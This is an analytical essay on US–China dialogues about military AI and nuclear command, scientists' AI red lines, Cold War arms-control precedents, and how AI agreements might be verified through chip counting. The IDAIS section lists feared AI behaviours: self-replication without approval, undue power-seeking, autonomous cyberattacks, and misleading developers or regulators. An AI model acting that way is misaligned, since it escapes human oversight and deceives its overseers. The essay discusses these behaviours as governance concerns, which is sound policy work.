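Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and unofficial dialogues Track II. At "Track 1.5" meetings, serving officials take part but speak only for themselves. Typically a think tank or university in each country picks a delegation, a foundation pays the costs, and the same people meet in private for years.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official, explained why governments find unofficial dialogues useful. Experts can look for policies that both countries might accept while the governments keep "total deniability", and unlike officials, they have time for long studies. Edelman's colleague Ryan Hass, who has also worked in government, found officials there sceptical about what outsiders could contribute. But sceptical officials lose little by allowing the talks, since they can ignore the results.

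An idea from these dialogues can reach an official text if participants brief officials, publish a paper that officials read, or take government jobs. In China, such ideas would naturally go to the foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles both AI and nuclear weapons, according to AsiaOne. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for these issues. Officials then have to persuade their colleagues and agree on wording with the other government. Official texts almost never credit outsiders, so it is hard to tell where an idea came from.

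### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Chris Meserole, one of its founders, said in Brookings' public discussion *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that AI was advancing quickly by 2018 while the US and Chinese governments hardly talked about it. The organisers feared that each country would misread the other's plans.

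Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the first Chinese and American delegations, the South China Morning Post reported. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, later led the American side. The teams had met eleven times by January 2025, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. They published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped them build trust.

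Early on, the two teams exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole explained that a country has a reason to cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures and will rush ahead. The memos showed each team that the other understood the failures.

The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with simple cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon that fires by accident. Some scenarios involved nuclear weapons. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, which let participants discuss the danger without defending their own side. At later in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Both delegations proposed scenarios that showed what they feared most.

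The teams took longer over definitions. They compared their first six terms in Munich in February 2024, each published its own glossary that August, and they added terms in March 2025 and January 2026. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) stresses that the American definitions are unofficial. The American entry for "meaningful human control" requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to have proper training and a tested weapon. That is a much higher standard than a human "being involved", the phrase Bessent used after the Shenzhen summit.

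### The proposals of September 2026

An earlier paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, included contributions from both delegations. In it, Sisson divided a military AI crisis into four phases: a malfunction or a government decision starts the crisis, a military system acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds. Kahl suggested a shared classification of AI incidents, standard procedures for communicating about them, and a promise not to use AI to fake messages on crisis lines.

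Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made more specific proposals in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published shortly before the Washington summit. The proposals resemble steps taken by nuclear rivals, which set up hotlines and agreed to leave some of each other's systems alone. The 1972 treaty on missile defence, for example, forbade interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance.

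| Proposal | Proposed by | What the two governments announced later that month |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure | Sisson | Nothing |
| AI may not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems | Jiang | Nothing; the passages on AI do not mention nuclear weapons |
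| Protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare | Jiang | Nothing |
| A shared definition of "meaningful human control" | Jiang | Nothing; Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control" without defining it |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | A channel for AI incidents, with no operator named, and separate work on military crisis communication |

Jiang wanted a shared definition because the two countries could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Two months later, the varying descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding showed that this risk is real.

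Sisson's rule would still let a commander order an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command. Kahl had earlier proposed a stricter pledge, that neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. The stricter version seems better, because a government that loses contact with its missiles will be alarmed whether a person or a machine started the attack. But it would require the two militaries to give up more, and they have not publicly accepted even the looser one. Other Brookings scholars thought, in the institution's paper on urgent AI risks, that red lines should wait until the two governments had rebuilt some trust.

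Only the hotline has a clear counterpart in what the governments announced, and the idea was not unique to this dialogue. Godek and Elmgren recommended a standing dialogue on AI incidents the same month, and Elmgren and Koh separately proposed an incident channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had also announced their plan for an incident line before Trump and Xi met. Jiang's paper appeared less than three weeks before the summit, so it probably came too late to be the source of the plan. Earlier private discussions could still have contributed, but nothing published shows that they did.

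### Who deserves credit for Lima

The claim that these dialogues influenced the Lima affirmation is better supported. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* stated that both teams agreed humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same principle seven months later.

Participants believe the two events are connected. Kahl said in January 2025 that the team was proud the presidents had endorsed a principle that participants in the dialogue had agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further, attributing the progress to the glossary. Neither cited a government document or an official who had helped draft the sentence.

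The American government did not need the dialogue to suggest the principle, because it had already made a broader promise with France and Britain in 2022, while Kahl was at the Pentagon. The idea may have passed from the government into the dialogue. It is more plausible that the dialogue influenced Beijing. Chinese participants could have told officials that the two governments could agree on a short sentence about nuclear decisions without exposing China's military plans. But the governments were also in direct contact, so Chinese officials could have learned this from American diplomats.

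Hass called the Geneva talks of May 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Nine rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had not prevented this. The Geneva talks are therefore evidence against the broader claim, published in China-US Focus, that unofficial dialogues laid "an important foundation" for official talks on AI.

### The scientists' red lines

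Most participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are computer scientists. The dialogues took place in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. According to the organisers' list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua signed the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed those from Beijing and Venice. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Other participants include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

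The best-known text is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting. The scientists wanted to prevent AI systems from doing five things:

- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- taking actions to increase their own power unduly
- helping people build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own
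- misleading developers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines

In Venice, the scientists discussed enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. An international body could set standards, and countries could close their markets to developers that did not comply. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that the scientists also wanted governments to agree on how to prepare for emergencies, including by registering models.

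Governments came closest to taking up the red lines in Seoul, two months after the Beijing meeting. Ministers there promised to identify risk thresholds for several of the dangers on the scientists' list. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this as setting red lines. Bengio was leading the scientific report for that summit, so the scientists' ideas could have reached ministers through him, but AI companies and government institutes were already working on similar thresholds. China did not sign, and the next summit did not follow up the promise.

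The organisers report in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement when they met the scientists privately, but no known Chinese commitment followed. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* reports that in September 2025 Hinton and many others were still asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments have not reached an agreement, with less than a month left.

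### What Pugwash can show

Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes the scientists in Beijing as saying that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental co-ordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The best-known example of such co-ordination is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in a Canadian village in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, later credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the NPT, the 1963 test ban and the 1972 limits on missile defence.

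The test ban negotiations include a documented case of an idea moving from scientists to a leader. The American and Soviet governments had been arguing about how to detect secret underground tests. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, scientists from both countries suggested sealed, automatic earthquake sensors, which they called "black boxes". That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. But he would accept only two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted more, so the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests and did not need the black boxes.

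Public pressure is another explanation for the test ban treaty. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 spread fallout across the Pacific and alarmed the public. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal against testing, which 11,000 scientists signed within months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) lists the test ban among the cases showing that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

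Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and private citizen, may have mattered more than any conference. Kennedy agreed in November 1962 that Cousins should approach Khrushchev, and Cousins carried messages between the two leaders for months. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* credits him with persuading Kennedy to make the conciliatory speech that preceded the final test ban negotiations.

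The case that Pugwash influenced policy is stronger on missile defence. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected this argument when US defense secretary Robert McNamara made it to him in June 1967, and defended the right to build defences. A year later Moscow agreed to negotiate on them, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two sites.

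Soviet scientists who had heard the argument against missile defenses at Pugwash and related meetings had years to explain it at home. But McNamara had also made it officially, Moscow's own system had technical problems, and the United States had begun building a rival one. The case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* concludes that the discussions may have been necessary for the Soviet Union to propose extensive limits, but not for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty itself, since Moscow might have accepted an American proposal anyway. That seems fair. The talks probably made the treaty easier to reach, although nobody can show that it would have failed without them.

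### Who attends and what they may say

Critics object that these groups select people who already agree. This is a serious problem for IDAIS, because scientists who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe have little reason to attend or sign. The statements show that respected Chinese and Western scientists share this concern, but not how common it is. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants disagree with each other more. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, doubted that current methods would lead to AI as capable as people at most tasks, while Xiao described a fierce debate on this within China. But most participants believe in dialogue, so their agreement is weak evidence that a sceptical general would accept the same rule.

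Another objection is that Chinese participants cannot speak freely. Schneider noted that the Americans could discuss their government's published policies on military AI, while the Chinese side had yet to publish comparable ones. A scholar in Beijing who contradicted the official position would take a risk that a colleague in Washington would not. The dialogue is therefore a poor way to learn what Chinese experts privately think, but it may help Americans judge what Beijing would tolerate. Jiang would probably not have published a proposal to ban autonomous attacks against nuclear command if Chinese officials found the idea unacceptable. Soviet scientists at Pugwash worked under tighter control, and their ties to the government limited what they said but also let them report to people in power.

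To settle whether the dialogue influenced the official texts, historians would need drafts, briefing papers or testimony from the officials who wrote them. Such records on Lima and Washington may stay closed for decades. The influence of the dialogue's methods may be easier to trace. A Tsinghua expert quoted in *China, US launch AI dialogue* wants the official talks to include scenario exercises and work on terminology, which the unofficial teams have done for years. If officials adopted these methods and brought in people who had used them, the dialogue's influence would be much easier to show than it is for a sentence on human control.

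## Secrecy, verification and rivalry as obstacles to agreement

Some obstacles to agreement are the same in every forum. A government has to let others inspect its activities to prove that it is keeping a promise, and what they learn may help them in a war. This risk is harder to avoid with AI than with missiles, because military and civilian AI look alike and the technology is spreading through many systems. The leading powers also disagree about whether they want international AI rules. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI. Later that day he, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks.

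### Proving compliance without exposing secrets

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the obstruction to the risk that inspections would help the United States, which was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

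Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state can secretly build up arms, and a rival can respond by arming itself or going to war. Both would save money if the first state agreed not to arm in return for concessions. The agreement must be transparent enough for the rival to catch cheating. It must also be secure, meaning that the rival does not learn so much from inspections that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement.

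An agreement without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds within one period with probability λ. *G* is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded than if its rival caught and punished it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is also the most the cheat can lose. The rival detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and δ, which is below 1, discounts the future.

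Suppose δ is 0.9, the agreement creates a value of 1, and an attempt costs 0.1, succeeds one time in five and is worth 4 if it succeeds. The rival must be able to detect at least 61 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If success were worth 5, the rival would have to detect at least 86 per cent.

Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they may also improve the rival's prospects in a war. If that advantage is too large, no level of inspection is both transparent enough to detect cheating and secure enough for the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look everywhere.

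The great powers managed to limit battleships between the world wars because they could check compliance without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted these partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, a "bareness of the cupboard" that the head of the Royal Navy's ministry worried about exposing.

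Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. American experts devised a sensor for a factory exit that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

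Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three historical settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. The figure does not measure how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented. Some governments also wanted superiority or did not trust any agreement to last.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

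They applied this test to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

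Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone", which satellites entered in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that verifying compliance with a complete ban was impossible, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

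Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI, although a plant that enriches fuel for reactors can also enrich uranium for bombs. Nuclear facilities are few and mostly separate from the rest of a country's forces, so an inspector learns little about tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s, West Germany worried that inspectors would spy on its industry for the Soviet Union, but it also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

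The history of missile talks supports both theories. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but the superpowers limited long-range missiles in 1972 without on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By 1970 it was putting missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, which suggests that seeing the rockets was only part of the problem.

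AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it only in their conclusion, where they predict that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to be indistinguishable from civilian AI unless an inspector can examine its inner workings, which governments will refuse to show. This forecast comes from the general theory, and its accuracy depends on what an agreement limits.

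### Missiles, nuclear command and model training

A limit on missile silos is relatively easy to check because silos have no civilian use, take a long time to build and are visible from space. Other countries can count them in satellite photographs without learning how the missiles work.

AI in nuclear command is hard to verify without exposing military secrets. A program that sorts radar signals for an early-warning centre may closely resemble one that an airport uses, and it can run on ordinary computers in a bunker. To find out what it does, inspectors would have to examine the software, the data it receives and the instructions given to the officers who use it. They would also learn which attacks the system tends to miss and how long the government needs to respond, which would help an enemy plan a first strike.

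Training advanced models falls somewhere in between. It takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which need big buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can find the main sites. But they cannot tell from a photograph what the chips are computing. The same building might be used to train a new model one week and to answer customers' questions the next.

If an agreement limited all training above a certain size, whatever its purpose, inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when governments could in principle have banned all motor vehicles to stop each other building mechanised armies. Such a ban would have been easy to verify but would have cost the civilian economy far too much. A general limit on training would also have a high civilian cost, and governments would accept it only if they thought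 the danger outweighed this cost.

### Why human control is hard to check

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is harder to verify than a limit on the number of weapons. Software can change in minutes, so an inspector's findings might soon be out of date. A government could also show inspectors one version and run another. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see any version, though, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

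Even complete access would not settle whether people were really deciding. Suppose the records show that officers approved all of the last 1,000 warnings an AI system passed to them. The records would look the same whether the officers had examined each warning carefully and found the system reliable or had pressed a button without thinking.

A better test would be to insert false warnings into drills and see whether the officers rejected them. A government could do this privately and learn a lot. But if it shared the detailed results to reassure a rival, it would also show the rival which false warnings its officers believed. Disclosing only that it runs such drills would be safer but much less convincing.

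The narrowest version of the commitment may not need much checking. Political leaders rarely want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons, so they have little temptation to break a promise to keep it. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for that situation, although in most accounts people still took part in the final step.

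States would be more tempted to break the broader promise, which covers the information and advice behind a decision, because faster warnings and better planning have obvious military value. Even an officer's own government might not see the officer's gradual loss of independent judgement as a violation. The Lima affirmation of 2024 can therefore be fairly credible without inspections, but the wider demand in the General Assembly's resolution cannot.

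Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should regulate behaviour when they cannot inspect a capability. The proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to restrict AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command fit this approach because they do not depend on what software either side owns. However, governments can respond to a violation only after it has happened. That might be acceptable for a network intrusion, but a response after an unauthorised nuclear launch would be useless.

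### Counting chips instead of reading code

Researchers who think AI agreements are verifiable start with the hardware. A country needs thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and inspectors can count chips without reading an algorithm. This is a good reply to Vaynman and Volpe's forecast, at least for training, because counting chips, like the sensor at the missile factory, lets inspectors check one thing without exposing most other secrets.

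*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys verification methods and rates their feasibility. One of the more promising is to guard a data centre's boundary and check everything that passes through its gates, so that nobody can secretly add or remove chips. The survey rates this as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than two years to prepare. American and Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on missile factories. Most large data centres already have fences and cameras, but foreign inspectors would need to see the images or install their own cameras.

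Monitoring a site's entrance does not reveal what the chips inside are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban large-scale training and let a technical body restrict how chips operate, for instance by limiting the numerical precision of their calculations to help distinguish AI from other work. If the body still could not be sure how a site was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The draft compares these measures to the work of the IAEA, which increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

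| Method | What exists | What is only proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Governments have used them to check missile limits since the 1970s, and they can find large data centres | Using them to check an agreed limit on data centres |
| Guarded boundaries and gates | Arms inspectors have used them at missile factories | Joint monitoring of chips entering and leaving data centres |
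| Cameras inside buildings | Data centre operators and the IAEA use them | Cameras that international inspectors install to watch chips |
| Restrictions on chip operations | Chips already support several levels of numerical precision | Treaty limits on precision, with outside checks |
| Switching off chips | Operators can do this at any time | Continuous confirmation by inspectors |

No international body checks AI chips in any of these ways under a treaty. The technical work is further along than the political work, since governments have not agreed on what inspectors would look for.

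The survey warns that some checks become difficult in a data centre that mixes older, less efficient chips with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds. It suggests that governments might also want to monitor network traffic, in case someone moves a model's weights to another site, but does not go into detail. This would be more intrusive, because the same cables may carry customers' data and military work.

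Secret sites are a more serious problem. To find them, inspectors would first need a reliable count of the chips already in each country, including smuggled ones. If researchers found ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power, a threshold based on large data centres would miss those models. Counting chips would also do very little to verify that humans control nuclear weapons, since early-warning software may run on only a few machines.

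"Insurmountable" seems too strong a word for the obstacles to training limits. Coe and Vaynman's two requirements could probably both be met at the largest sites if inspectors were confined to the gates and the server racks. Whether a rival would feel safe depends mainly on how much dangerous work it thought others could do elsewhere.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could also help by telling the other side only whether a country had complied. But both governments would have to trust the inspector to report violations honestly and to keep out spies, and the experience in Iraq explains why some governments would not trust one.

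### American, Chinese and Russian positions on AI rules

Trump gave his clearest statement against international AI rules at the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him saying that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He then said the United States opposed regulation or anything else that would "control and stifle" the technology, and would not allow it.

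Reports differ on one important word. IANS has Trump opposing "robust regulation", while Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, report that he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) also uses the Turkish word for "globalist". The "globalist" wording is more likely, and it fits American policy better, because Washington has rejected control by international bodies while agreeing to a dialogue with China. On the same day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

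The American position rests largely on competition. Lonergan quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, a rule that slows the leading country is dangerous unless it slows the others equally, and nobody can yet verify that it would. American critics of arms control add that Washington tends to keep respecting agreements after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiations. Their concern is reasonable, but it supports demanding verification more than refusing to discuss rules. During the Cold War, the United States was usually the side asking for inspections, because Soviet society was much more closed than its own.

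China speaks much more favourably of common rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Shenzhen he urged APEC's members to keep trade and technology development open. Beijing argues that AI is a shared danger and also a source of growth that no country should keep from others, an argument that supports its case against American chip controls.

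China is also competing to lead. Lonergan notes that its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. She adds that Beijing regards AI partly as a risk to the Communist Party's security. That could make inspections especially unwelcome, since someone examining a Chinese model might learn how the state censors information or watches its citizens. In his reported remarks in Shanghai and Shenzhen, Xi did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers.

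Russia argues that existing law is enough for AI in weapons, while its UN draft on civilian AI seeks wider access to the technology. Russia is behind the United States and China in advanced AI, so it gains from UN rules that open up the technology, but it is also fighting a war in which autonomous weapons are useful. Both positions leave the Russian government free to decide for itself.

### States that bear the risk without a say

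Guterres's argument that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it applies to nuclear risk too. Fallout crosses borders, and a large nuclear war could ruin harvests on other continents, so governments without nuclear weapons have good reason to ask for a say.

The Shenzhen summit gave other governments new reason to worry. The leaders of three countries issued a declaration on UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts while the others waited to learn what was in it. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI told Reuters, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." His complaint was about courts and international norms, but it also applies to AI.

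The case for small groups is strong when rivals are negotiating a first agreement, but it does not justify keeping other governments uninformed. Its proponents also underestimate how much some of those governments could contribute. Advanced chips depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, so a system for tracking chips would work poorly without those three governments. Countries that neither rival distrusts could also supply inspectors.

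Smaller states would still have little power to punish a violation by Washington or Beijing. They might realistically demand reports on whether the two powers were complying, and prompt warning of accidents that could reach their territory. Neither demand would require the powers to give up their veto over the terms.

### Does a race rule out agreement?

In 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In 1972, when each was still planning for war with the other, they limited missile defences and long-range missiles. These agreements are evidence against the strong form of a claim made by many opponents of AI limits, that no government will accept restraint while it fears losing a race.

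Rivalry can even be a reason to sign an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. It finds that the Nixon administration combined all three in negotiating the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government may accept a limit because it fears an accident, wants to save money or expects the limit to hurt its rival more. The two sides can sign even if they disagree about who benefits.

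Coe and Vaynman's model also weakens the race argument. If inspectors could detect cheating at once without exposing other secrets, a government could respond to a rival that had started racing again just as it would have without an agreement, so even a very large prize for winning would not prevent a deal. However, this result assumes that the agreement does not slow the response. A country that had closed laboratories and lost researchers might need months to restart, which could be a long time in AI.

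The failures of Cold War arms control are just as relevant. The superpowers still built tens of thousands of warheads, and their talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times. They agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after signing it. An AI treaty without verification could be violated in the same way. Biotechnology, like AI, has many civilian uses, and a secret laboratory is hard to recognise.

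The missile agreements also differed in timing, because they came when the two sides had roughly equal forces and each could destroy the other whatever happened next. In AI, the United States leads and hopes to stay ahead, while China hopes to catch up. A limit at current levels would favor the United States, and a limit that let China catch up would be hard to defend in Washington. Both governments may also believe that the first to build much more capable AI would gain a decisive advantage, whereas neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected that from a few more missiles in 1972.

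The race therefore makes limits on advanced AI much harder, but not impossible, to negotiate. It is a poor reason to refuse agreements that don't limit capabilities, such as accident notification or a ban on interfering with nuclear command, because a government can accept those and keep competing.

Political change could also improve the chances of agreement. Vaynman's newer work, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary. However, the US–China talks on AI lapsed after the last change of leaders.

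The latest example of rivals agreeing is the modest *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which Xi, Putin and Trump issued in Shenzhen. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence on nuclear war and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date, did not mention AI and announced no negotiations on limiting weapons. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact. Those officials could at least begin with subjects that require no inspections.
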